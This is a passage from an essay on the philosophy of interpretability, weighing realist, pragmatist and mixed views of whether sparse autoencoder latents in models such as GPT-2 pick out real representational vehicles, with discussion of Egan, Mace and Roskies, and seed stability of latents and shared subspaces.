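A realist about vehicles can reply to Mace that agreement on causal role is better evidence than agreement on shape. If two independently trained autoencoders yield latents that change the output in the same way, the simplest explanation is that both have found something the network uses. Li's results support this reply for some latents, at least in image models.

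But autoencoders that differ only in their seeds aren't fully independent, because they share a training objective. In the example of colours and shapes, every large autoencoder might learn a "blue square" latent, and removing it would have the same effect each time. The sparsity objective could produce this match even if later layers responded to blue and to square separately. Finding the same unit with tools that have different biases, such as a probe, a small dictionary and a large one, would be stronger evidence that it belongs to the network.

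The pragmatic alternative is to choose units to suit the purpose. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's latents as a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes for each task. Someone who wants to suppress all discussion of chemistry may need one broad latent, while someone correcting a fact about a single element needs a narrow one, and neither would be wrong about the network.

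The evidence fits a mixed view better than pragmatism alone. In this view, the researcher chooses how finely to divide the activations, and the network limits which divisions she will find repeatedly. Half of the latents in GPT-2 recur in nearly every run, but this stops when the weights are random. Pragmatism alone doesn't explain either result, because the researcher's purposes are the same in both experiments.

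In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan combines realism and pragmatism in a different way. She holds that vehicles are real physical structures that carry out computations, while their contents are a gloss that scientists add to connect the computations with the outside world. She considers the gloss useful but not part of the theory proper.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists can't identify vehicles without assigning content. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something such as a visual cue, provisionally treat the cue as the content, and then revise the content, the function and the vehicle together. A revision can change the candidate vehicle, for example from a single cell to a whole population. Because content guides the whole process, Mace and Roskies think Egan can't leave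 it outside the theory. They expect her position to collapse into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and contents.

In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that identifying vehicles requires looking for an experimental variable. This concession need not undermine her realism, because how a researcher finds a state can differ from what makes it that state. A researcher needs statements labelled true or false to fit a truth probe, but the effect of the resulting direction on later layers doesn't depend on those labels. The objection is stronger when content also determines the boundaries between vehicles, as it does when a researcher picks the dictionary size with the most interpretable latents.

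### A subspace instead of a direction

A realist could also respond to unstable latents by choosing a larger unit. Suppose that one autoencoder describes a four-dimensional subspace with latents along the four axes, and another uses the directions

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

The two sets of latents span the same subspace, but every cosine between them is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

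Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one autoencoder's unstable latents also described the unstable latents from other seeds well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one autoencoder worked almost as well in another.

They also created artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The 20 directions were real components of the data, so a latent's failure to recur doesn't show that it corresponds to nothing. Autoencoders may reliably find a subspace but not the individual directions in it, even when those directions are the underlying units.

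One of Li's results is compatible with shared subspaces, although it seems to count against them. When a latent had no close match, a weighted sum of all the other autoencoder's latents rarely had the same effect on the output. Such a sum can reproduce a latent that has split into several, but not one whose subspace has been divided along different axes. In the four-dimensional example, if the four coordinates vary independently and equally, the best weighted sum has an error of 0.75 at that layer, three times the limit for a pass. (This ignores the rule that latents can't have negative activations.) A better test would remove the whole subspace each autoencoder found and compare the effects. In the example, the two removals would be identical.

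In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is too large to plausibly represent any single content. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable latents effectively span 59 to 65 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. A random subspace with 450 dimensions would capture 59 per cent of an average vector's squared length, so we should expect some overlap between seeds. Removing such a large subspace would also disrupt many unrelated abilities. A small subspace, such as the plane of truth directions that Bürger and colleagues reported, is a better candidate if removing it changes the model's answers about truth and little else.

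Counting subspaces instead of directions can change the total considerably. In the artificial data, the plane could count as one vehicle, two dimensions or 20 separate directions. In GPT-2, merging the unstable latents would remove more than a thousand entries from the list, but the number of stable latents also varies with dictionary size. In the layer 7 runs that compared sizes, 44.7, 44.0 and 43.2 per cent of latents were stable in dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. The number of stable latents therefore rose from about 7,300 to 14,400 and then to 28,300, although the network was the same each time.
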